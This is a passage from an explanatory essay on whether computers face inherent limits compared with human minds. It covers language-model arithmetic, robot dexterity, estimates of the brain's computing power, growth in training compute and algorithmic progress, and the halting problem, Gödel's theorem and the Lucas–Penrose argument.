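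Dziri and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason why long calculations fail. If a model's mistakes are independent of one another, it gets each step right with probability *p*, and it rarely gets back to the right answer after a mistake, then it finishes *n* steps correctly with probability of about *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.98, it succeeds 55% of the time at 30 steps but 13% of the time at 100. They argued on this basis that transformers might be "inherently limited" in such tasks.

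The mathematics is sound, but it also applies to people who work through a calculation without checking it. The limit disappears if the model can detect and correct its mistakes, or pass the calculation to a tool that makes none. Dziri and colleagues suggested such remedies themselves, and restricted their claim to transformers working without help.

### How the models learned to calculate

Written-out reasoning, also called chain of thought, gives the model somewhere to keep its intermediate results. To multiply 487 by 956, it can write:

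1. 487 × 900 = 438,300
2. 487 × 50 = 24,350
3. 487 × 6 = 2,922
4. 438,300 + 24,350 + 2,922 = 465,572

The model runs through its layers again for every word or number it writes, using what it has written so far, so it no longer has to fit the whole calculation into one pass. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a few worked examples in the instructions raised a large model's score on school word problems from about 18% to 57%.

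But Dziri and colleagues had found that writing out the steps wasn't enough when the numbers got longer. Their model had learned by imitating correct solutions, so it had never practised finding its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a model instead tries a problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to a right answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training raised one model's score on a difficult American school competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, although the model had no worked solutions to copy. The model began to write longer solutions and go back over its steps. OpenAI trained its o1 model in a similar way. When the computer scientist Yuntian Deng tested it in September 2024, it could multiply numbers of up to about nine digits with decent accuracy, while the older GPT-4o struggled beyond four.

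The simplest remedy is to give the model a calculator by connecting it to a program that can run code. The model writes "487 * 956" instead of working out the answer, the program returns 465572, and the model copies that into its reply. The model can still choose the wrong numbers or operation, but it no longer makes mistakes in carrying. To do long multiplication, it now has to recognize when to calculate, which is closer to understanding language.

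### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, prompted a new argument about fundamental limits. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple compared them with similar models that answer directly, using puzzles whose size could be increased one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The direct models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On the largest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, which the researchers took as a sign that they shared the same fundamental limits.

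A reply appeared within days. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the test had confused reasoning with typing. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks require 32,767 moves, and the models had to list all of them. That was more text than they could produce. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution at all, and the test counted models as failing when they didn't solve them. Models that could not list the moves for 15 disks could still write a short program that listed them. (The reply has an odd history. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.)

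The reply is right about the impossible puzzles and the longest lists, but a limit on output doesn't explain all the failures. Ten disks take only 1,023 moves, which would fit comfortably within the limit, yet the models were already failing at around that size. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, although they had room for more.

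The formula from *Faith and Fate* gives a less dramatic explanation. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right will complete seven disks (127 moves) 88% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time, and 15 disks practically never. Its accuracy would seem to collapse even though it was equally reliable on every move. Copying out a thousand moves would take patience for a person too, and someone who knew how to program would probably write a program instead. The experiment shows that the models of 2025 were unreliable over long sequences when they worked without tools. This is a real weakness, but it doesn't establish a limit on reasoning.

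AI has improved quickly at mathematics since then. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. After finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier in September and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Every problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, so the result is better evidence of AI's ability in closed domains than of its ability to choose which questions are worth asking.

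### What the reversal does to premise 2

GPT-4 was bad at arithmetic because of how it represented numbers and how it had learned, even though the computers running it were as good at arithmetic as ever. To produce each word of a wrong answer, their chips carried out an enormous number of multiplications, practically all of them correctly. In 2023, someone who had used only language models might have concluded that computers are naturally good with words and hopeless with numbers, and would have had as much evidence as Dreyfus had for the opposite view in 1965.

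The reversal is therefore strong evidence against the usual argument for premise 2, which draws conclusions about the nature of the computer from a list of weaknesses. A machine's strengths and weaknesses depend on the method it uses. When programmers replaced hand-written rules with trained networks, the strengths and weaknesses almost swapped places on the same kind of hardware. When they added written-out reasoning and calculators, much of the new weakness went away.

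A defender of premise 2 could reply that every method seems to have some weakness, and that programs may be unable to escape a trade-off between exactness and flexibility. People seem to show this trade-off, since they are flexible but calculate badly. But a person with a calculator is both flexible and exact, and so is a model with one. The defender would need to name an ability that no combination of programs could supply, and the history of arithmetic in language models doesn't suggest one.

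### What robots can do in late 2026

Moravec's original claim looks strongest for robots. In *Physical Learning for Robotics*, Posa (2025) wrote that robots could not match even a toddler's dexterity, and that the gap between robots and abstract AI was widening.

However, some physical skills are harder for robots than others. As Fortune (2025) reported, humanoid robots can do backflips, but many struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, robots sprinted faster than people and set records in the high jump, according to The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’*. This fits poorly with the evolutionary explanation. Animals ran and jumped long before any of them had hands, so running should be harder to reproduce than using hands.

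The distinction between closed and open domains explains the difference better. A backflip on a flat floor depends mostly on the robot's own body, which engineers can simulate well, so the robot can practise in simulation as often as they like. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the American robot maker Figure, says the company trained one layer of its control software in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. Handling a glass of water is a more open task, because the glass may be wet, fragile, nearly full or hidden behind a bottle, and every kitchen is different. *π0.5* (2025), an announcement from Physical Intelligence, another American robotics company, says doing even simple tasks in new places with new objects is the biggest challenge, ahead of agility and dexterity.

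Few tests directly measure whether machine strengths and weaknesses form a lasting pattern. The table lists some of the clearest results, but they come from different tasks and cannot be compared with one another.

| Test | Conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, December 2025 | Everyday tasks such as using a key or washing a greasy pan, after training on each task | 52% on average |
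| Figure, September 2026 | Tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% of trials |
| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | Ten household and industrial tasks for a simulated humanoid, in scenes that differed from those used for practice | 61% for the best model |

Figure's trial is the most relevant because its robots had learned the tasks elsewhere, with no training in the 30 homes. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that a version trained without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour succeeded in 9% of attempts. Figure kept the other training conditions the same, so most of the difference came from the data. The company reported these results itself, and it says general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. Even with a 56% success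 rate, a robot given five independent chores a day would complete all of them on only about one day in eighteen.

Factories make the problem easier by controlling the surroundings. During a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in 2025, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, roughly one every 50 seconds. BMW had put up extra barriers and improved the plant's wireless network. The robot also repeated the same task throughout, so the pilot provides little evidence of how it would perform in unfamiliar places.

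In the Artificial Analysis test, nine language models wrote code to steer a simulated robot. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that all nine earned full marks for finding their way through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they put five dishes in the rack. Whenever the robot lifted a box onto a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms without using its fingers.

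### Brooks's case on dexterity and the replies

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that today's humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands well because the companies building them are collecting the wrong data. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, he argues, after engineers put the raw signal into a form that kept what people need. Speech programs, for example, cut sound into short overlapping frames and split it into bands of frequencies, using techniques from telephone research. People had spent more than a century learning to record and transmit sound and pictures, but nobody has a comparable way to record touch, transmit it and play it back.

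Human hands depend on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks described two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes four times as long. Yet Figure and Tesla had said they would train robots mainly on video of people at work, which doesn't record what those people felt. Brooks also thinks that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, whereas most robots learn to go directly from sensing to movement. He expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

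The match experiment supports him less than it first appears. The woman did light the match, so feeling in her fingertips made her faster but wasn't strictly necessary. But she could still feel the rest of her hand, and she had learned to light matches with all her senses working, which no robot has done.

The best reply comes from a set of challenges that Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, designed to be too hard for robots without a sense of touch. They included spreading peanut butter, turning a sock inside out and opening a door with a key. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) announced first solutions to most of them. The company had usually collected less than nine hours of data for each task. An ordinary vision and language model given the same final training, but no earlier training on robots, completed none of the tasks.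 Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" robots that rely on vision, and said that the company's robots had no force sensors.

Physical Intelligence concludes that missing data explains Moravec's paradox. People post proofs and programs online, but nobody writes down how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, because everyone already knows how and no one could put it into words. If so, robots should improve as companies record more physical work, and Figure's jump from 9% to 56% fits that prediction.

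Brooks still has good answers. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded only about half the time at tasks they had trained for. Figure tested its robots on towels, beds and untidy rooms, and Holson himself had already explained that a robot can fold a towel without sensing force because it can see whether its grip is good. Figure has also added touch sensors to its robots' fingertips and cameras to their palms, which suggests its engineers no longer think video from a distance is enough.

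By late 2026 the mechanical hand may not be the main obstacle. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands match or surpass human dexterity, but that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, especially in a dusty factory or a greasy kitchen. Better control software can also help without a new model. In an experiment by the company Robocurve, GPT-6 Astra had to stand three bottles upright using robot arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and in all 10 after programmers let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once.

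Brooks's forecast would be wrong if a company made a profit from humanoids with some dexterity before late 2035. Even if the forecast is right, it will not support premise 2, because he blames sensors, data and learning methods, and he recommends that investors fund university research to improve them.

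## Hardware, methods and data as causes of the gaps

Brooks blames sensors, data and learning methods for the clumsiness of today's robots. Moravec put more of the blame on slow computers. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls that the machines in AI and robotics laboratories became much cheaper between the 1970s and about 1990 but stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). In the mid-1990s, when expensive workstations reached 100 MIPS, robots began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances at speed. If slow hardware was the main cause, decades of failed programs are evidence of the limits of the computers of the time rather than of computation in general.

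### The computing power of a brain

To predict when hardware would stop being the obstacle, Moravec needed to know how fast a computer would have to be. He started with the retina, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job for robots. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the calculation:

1. The retina reports on about a million patches of the image, roughly ten times a second. Each report indicates an edge or a movement.
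2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that all brain tissue computes about as much as the retina. The result also depends on how one measures size. Moravec had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. The neuron counts in his 1998 chapter (100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain) would give only 10¹².

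Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have enough power to match the human brain in the 2020s. He checked his estimate against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS. That is about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought Kasparov might plausibly apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

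Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making the estimate. He gives most weight to one that counts the signals passing between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (the junctions between neurons), and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second overall. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

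Physics sets a rough upper limit on how fast the brain can compute. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that either. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind persuasive but not airtight.

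| | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Brain, Moravec | 10¹⁴ |
| Brain, Carlsmith | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Brain, Erdil | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ |
| One Nvidia B200, a chip used in current AI data centres | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Largest known AI data centre, 2026 | 7 × 10²⁰ |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that the data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one modern chip is in the middle of the range for a brain. The data centre would nearly match a brain even if Carlsmith's least likely figure were right.

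Moravec's hardware forecast came true early. By 2020, as Carlsmith noted, a chip that performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP a second cost around $10,000. Nobody could make it think like a person, partly because its memory was too small. Even if a single B200 chip can do the brain's arithmetic, it holds only about 0.19 terabytes, so storing the roughly 100 terabytes in a brain's connections takes over 500 of them.

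Software is the larger problem. Carlsmith's figures assume that the right program already exists, but it may be very hard to create. Training a program also takes far more computing than running it. One image network he cites used about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

### A billionfold increase in training

Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. Epoch AI has estimated it for hundreds of systems:

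| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

From AlexNet to Grok 4, training compute grew by a factor of about 1.1 billion in just under 13 years, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI found nearly the same rate when it fitted a line to 428 notable models since 2010, with a best estimate of 4.7-fold a year and a range of 4.3 to 5.2. Most of the growth came from companies spending more, and a smaller part from better chips.

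The figures for recent models are less certain because companies rarely publish them. Epoch AI used remarks about the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate its training compute at between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations, a ninefold range. In September 2026, Epoch's list still showed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, more than a year after the model's release. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have trained larger models without disclosing it.

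Erdil compared the computation done by the brain with that used to train language models, and argued that machines no longer lack the hardware. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, the brain has performed 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations in that time. Training GPT-3 took a number of operations at the bottom of that range, and training GPT-4 took more than the top. Both models were also trained on far more text than any person has read. Erdil reasoned that they would have been superhuman if they had learned as efficiently as the brain does. He concluded that the brain must have better algorithms, at least for some tasks.

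The comparison leaves out the evolution of the brain, which no newborn has to repeat. It also treats intelligence as one thing, although Erdil himself points out that many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer questions about them. But his argument rules out the simplest hardware explanation, because GPT-4 was trained with about 45 million times as much compute as AlexNet and still got many three-digit multiplications wrong.

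### Old chess programs on new computers

Researchers can rarely tell how much of a system's progress came from hardware, because new programs and new machines arrive together. Chess is an exception, since a program from one year can run on a computer from another.

Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, tested a claim he had heard from two strong players, that chess programs had improved in the previous ten years only because computers had. He ran the new Komodo 8 on a phone and the 2006 program Deep Shredder 10 on a desktop computer that he measured as about 50 times faster. Komodo won four games and drew two. Six games are very few, and some readers disputed the factor of 50 or objected that a program from 2006 couldn't make full use of a newer processor. Still, if the two players had been right, Komodo should have lost badly.

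*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. Over those eight years, a good home computer became about eight times faster at running the program. The old version needed about 32 times more computing to play as well as the new one, so by this measure better software contributed more than better hardware. With eight times more computing, the old version closed 30% to 50% of the rating gap, depending on the rating list used. The games were quick, so these shares could differ at tournament speed.

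The same experimenter had earlier worked in the other direction, limiting the 2016 chess program Stockfish 8 to the number of positions that older computers could examine. By this estimate, it would have matched Kasparov on a 100 MHz home computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him. The experiment used published speeds of old processors instead of an actual 1994 machine, and a modern neural-network chess program was less suited to slow hardware.

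This also weakens Moravec's check. The 1994 computer ran at about 70 MIPS, less than a millionth of his estimate for the brain. So the power of a human champion's brain is a poor guide to how much computing a task needs once somebody has found a good method.

Programmers in 1994 lacked the computing power to test ideas on a large scale, as well as good ideas. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change by having versions of the program play thousands of games on volunteers' computers. In 1994 nobody could have afforded to find the improvements this way, even though a home computer could have run the resulting program.

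### How fast methods improve

Better methods have also reduced the computing neural networks need. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI found that a network could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute than in 2012. Go programs improved faster. Epoch AI estimates that the first version of KataGo, from 2019, took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, about 80 times less than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

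The estimates for language models differ much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, collects three that nearly agree. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the gain at around threefold, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware from the falling price of running models. But *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts it at about sixtyfold.

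Over three years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to 27-fold and a sixtyfold yearly gain to 216,000-fold. The estimates differ partly because *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running a model, while MIRI estimates the cost of training a new model to reach a score that others have already reached. Developers who are catching up can copy published methods and train on the answers of stronger models. MIRI's figure also depends on subjective weights for different levels of performance. Epoch AI considers very fast progress likely, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

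Epoch AI adds that most of the gain may come from better training data, not from new algorithms. If so, the gains that people credit to "algorithms" come partly from selecting, cleaning and writing text.

Methods and hardware are also hard to separate because some methods bring large benefits only at a large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traced 88% of the gains it could reconstruct up to 2023 to two changes that would have brought little benefit to a researcher with a small computer. One replaced an older type of network with the transformer, and the other improved the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. The 88% is a share of the factors of ten in the total gain. If the total were 10,000-fold, or four factors of ten, the two changes would account for about 3,300-fold and everything else for threefold.

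### Why neural networks had to wait

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in 1986. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, used the same main ideas. The 23-year gap between the two networks is the best evidence for the view that hardware and data held AI back.

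Training LeCun's network on about 7,300 small images took three days on a workstation. Training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take around 15,000 years on a computer that does a million operations a second, about the speed Moravec gave for laboratory machines of the 1980s. Alex Krizhevsky, who built AlexNet with Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, trained it in under a week on two graphics cards made for computer games. Graphics processors suit neural networks because they do the same simple arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, as a game does to colour the pixels on a screen.

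A faster computer alone would not have been enough to build AlexNet in 1989. AlexNet needed 1.2 million labelled photographs, and nobody could have collected them before people had digital cameras and the web. It also used newer training methods, including a simpler nonlinear step that made the network learn several times faster.

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, repeated LeCun's experiment. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop. Karpathy then applied methods developed in the 33 years since, while keeping the original images and about the same size of network, which reduced errors by around 60%. Adding training images without the new methods helped less. He expected further large gains to require a bigger network, and therefore more computing. The experiment involved one small task, but it shows that later methods would have helped even with the data of 1989. However,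 researchers discovered most of these methods by training many networks, which was far too slow when each took three days.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* drew a general rule from this history. He saw the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a task into a program, which helps at first and satisfies them, but progress then levels off. Eventually a rival approach wins by using more computation for search and learning, the two methods he thought could make use of unlimited computing power. Sutton advised researchers to build methods that can discover what people know instead of building that knowledge in.

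The essay explains well why researchers kept making the same mistake. Computing power is roughly fixed over the few years of a typical project, so building in human knowledge is the quickest way to improve a program. But computing becomes thousands of times cheaper over a few decades, and programs that can't use the extra computing power fall behind.

Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had designed convolution into image networks because they knew a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture. People also label the training images and design each network. He added that chips were no longer improving as quickly as before, and that the cost of electricity was a reason to prefer cleverer methods to larger ones.

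Chess supports Sutton's argument less than he suggested. He attributed Deep Blue's victory to massive search, but its designers had spent most of their time before the rematch on an evaluation function that encoded human knowledge. Go fits his argument better, since AlphaZero surpassed AlphaGo without training on human games.

The evidence on language models supports a more modest version of the lesson. Methods matter a great deal, but the most valuable ones let a program use more computing. The transformer, for example, is a human invention with almost no knowledge of grammar or facts built into it, and its advantage over earlier networks grows with the amount of computing.

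Sutton's rule, to use methods that improve with more computation, is also hard to apply in advance. In 1990, neural networks did not appear to be one of these methods, because nobody had enough computing power to test them at scale.

### How long computing power can keep growing

If growing computing power closed many of the old gaps, forecasters need to know how long that growth can continue. With fivefold growth each year, the largest training run of 2030 would take 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 3,000 times as much as Grok 4. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's records, which Amazon built for Anthropic, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. If its chips ran at 40% of their top speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training in three weeks, or complete a run about five times as large in 100 days.

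The training run for 2030 would need about 650 such data centres for 100 days. They would draw around 700 gigawatts, more than the average electricity use of the United States, and cost over $20 trillion. Even if chips became five times cheaper and more efficient by then, training a single model would still take about 140 gigawatts and over $4 trillion. Fivefold growth therefore seems very unlikely to last until 2030.

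A slower increase is more realistic. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity as the tightest constraint. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and reaching it would require growth of about 3.3-fold a year.

The leading companies have so far sustained their growth partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending was growing fourfold a year. If that continued, it would exceed $1 trillion a year in less than two and a half years. According to Epoch AI, total investment in AI infrastructure is only now approaching that level. Once the leading companies use most of the available chips, they can grow only as fast as total chip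 production. Production is still rising quickly. Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026.

**Memory chips.** A model has to read its weights from memory for every word it produces. Nvidia's B200 chip can read about 8 trillion bytes a second. If each weight takes up one byte and the chip does one multiplication and one addition with it, the chip performs 16 trillion operations a second, less than 1% of its maximum. Companies use more of this capacity by answering many users at once, so that the chip uses each weight several times after reading it. But they still need large amounts of very fast memory, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of it. In October 2025 SK Hynix said it had already sold its entire production for 2026.

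**Data.** In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the world's stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, 20 times what Meta used to train Llama 3. For the best results, the amount of training text should grow roughly with the square root of the computing, so 20 times as much text is enough for 400 times as much computing. If computing grows fivefold each year from 2024, developers would use up the text in about four years. They can delay this by repeating text, generating new text with models, or using video, and problems with checkable answers need no human text. These replacements work best in mathematics and programming, and help much less with skills that depend on sensations nobody has recorded, such as how a wet glass feels.

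The limits of physics are much further away. An Nvidia B200 chip uses about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Even if each operation had to erase 1,000 bits, this would be over 100,000 times the minimum set by Landauer's principle. The practical limit for ordinary silicon chips is closer. In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that their efficiency could improve roughly 200-fold, which equals only a little over three years of fivefold annual growth.

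The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow because each improvement requires so much more computing than the last. In early experiments on language models, the error in predicting the next word fell in proportion to the computing raised to the power −0.05. Halving the error would therefore take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing. Ord has made a similar point about reinforcement learning. At first it took up a small part of training, so developers could increase it tenfold with little effect on the total computing. But xAI reported that Grok 4 used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for learning from text. Another tenfold increase from such an even split would multiply the total computing for the run by 5.5.

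Ord's arithmetic is right, but word prediction is an indirect measure of the abilities people care about. By the same formula, the roughly 11,000-fold increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 reduced the error by only 37%. Yet GPT-2 could barely keep a story coherent for a page, while GPT-4 passed professional exams. A small improvement in prediction can accompany a large one in ability, though this isn't guaranteed.

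Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, consider three paths plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. The third path depends on whether better methods can make up for slower growth in computing. If they raised efficiency threefold a year, they would make up for much of it. But a University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, found that researchers had needed large amounts of computing to develop and test the most important algorithmic advances. If this remains true, a shortage of chips would slow improvements in methods as well as growth in computing. Otherwise, efficiency could keep improving long after data centres stop growing.

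### Which gaps closed with more computing

More computing power helped most with image recognition, translation, and using context in ordinary text. In each case, researchers had a method that kept improving with scale, and people had already produced the data by taking photographs and writing for other purposes. Go needed no human data because a program could generate its own games.

Language models improved much more at arithmetic after a change of method than after years of growth in computing power. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3 and still multiplied badly, while using a calculator or writing out the steps removed most of the errors. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points higher when it kept its earlier reasoning between moves, with no change to its weights. Figure's robots succeeded far more often in unfamiliar homes after the company added data on human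 behaviour.

Some weaknesses have persisted despite larger models and longer computation. KataGo still loses to ring attacks even when it searches millions of positions. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that leading systems struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long tasks. A model the size of Grok 4 retains no more from yesterday's conversation than a small one does. More chips would make nightly retraining cheaper, but researchers would still need a way to stop it from erasing what the model had already learned.

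## Limits proved for every computer

Better hardware, data and methods have removed many of the weaknesses in premise 1, but they cannot remove the several limits that mathematicians have proved for all computers. These limits support premise 2 only if they rule out something that human intelligence requires, so it matters whether they also apply to people.

### One machine that can imitate the others

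*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes machines that jump from one definite state to another. Its example is a wheel that turns a third of a circle every second unless someone holds it with a lever. A lamp lights when the wheel is in one of its three positions. A small table gives the wheel's next position for every combination of wheel and lever positions. A digital computer can use this table to predict everything the wheel will do.

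A computer can imitate another computer in the same way. The machine at Manchester in 1950 had about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible states, far too many to list, but a program can work out each next state from the machine's rules. Turing called digital computers universal because any of them, with enough memory and time and the right program, can imitate any machine of this kind. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he planned in the nineteenth century but never finished, would have been universal too.

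The same computer could run any better program that someone writes, so a weakness of one program is not a weakness of computers. But universality does not guarantee speed, and a computer imitating another may be far too slow to be useful.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. Programmers would like a tester that reads any program, together with its input, and always answers correctly whether the program will stop. Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can write one. A modern version of the proof is short:

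1. Suppose someone has written such a tester.
2. A programmer uses it to build a second program, called Contrary. Contrary reads the text of a program and asks the tester whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the tester answers yes, Contrary runs forever. If the tester answers no, Contrary stops.
3. The programmer gives Contrary its own text. If the tester predicts that Contrary will stop, it runs forever. If the tester predicts that it will run forever, it stops.
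4. The tester is wrong either way, so a tester that is always right cannot exist.

This is an inherent limit, because the proof doesn't depend on a computer's speed, memory or design. But the proof rules out only a tester that is right about every program. Programmers use testers that sometimes answer "don't know."

People also have no general method for working out whether a program will ever stop. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. (4 is 2 + 2, 6 is 3 + 3 and 8 is 3 + 5.) Christian Goldbach raised the underlying question in 1742, and for more than 250 years mathematicians could not work out whether this program would ever stop.

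### Gödel's theorem and Turing's reply

Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem is about formal systems, which consist of fixed axioms and rules of proof that a machine could check. Such a system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Every consistent formal system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can express a statement that it can neither prove nor disprove.

The halting result similarly implies that no formal system can prove or disprove every statement of arithmetic without proving something false. Arithmetic can express statements such as "this program stops on this input". If a formal system proved or disproved every such statement and never proved anything false, a computer could generate its proofs one after another until it found one that settled whether a given program stops. But the halting result shows that no computer can settle this for every program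 and input.

Some people conclude that minds are superior to machines, since every machine has a question that it cannot answer and a person apparently can. Turing called this the mathematical objection. He replied that people had merely asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people give wrong answers too often themselves to be proud of finding a question that a machine cannot answer. Finding one also shows superiority over only that machine, and another machine may be able to answer the question.

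*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) extends the objection to language models that learn. Each training step changes the model's weights, producing a new finite system with its own undecidable statement, so the paper concludes that no amount of training removes the limit. But a mathematician who adopts a new axiom to settle one statement is also left with a new undecidable one. *Paradigms for computation*, an online essay, points out that people choose axioms to describe things they have encountered in the world, and that computers that receive a rich stream of input can adapt to it too.

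### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to turn Gödel's theorem into a proof in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. In outline, they argue as follows:

1. Suppose that everything a mathematician can prove is what some formal system, F, can prove.
2. By Gödel's theorem, there is a statement G that F cannot prove if F is consistent. In effect, G states that F cannot prove G.
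3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

Penrose concluded that human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. If he were right, that would be enough to support premise 2, because the limit would apply to every digital computer and lie below human ability.

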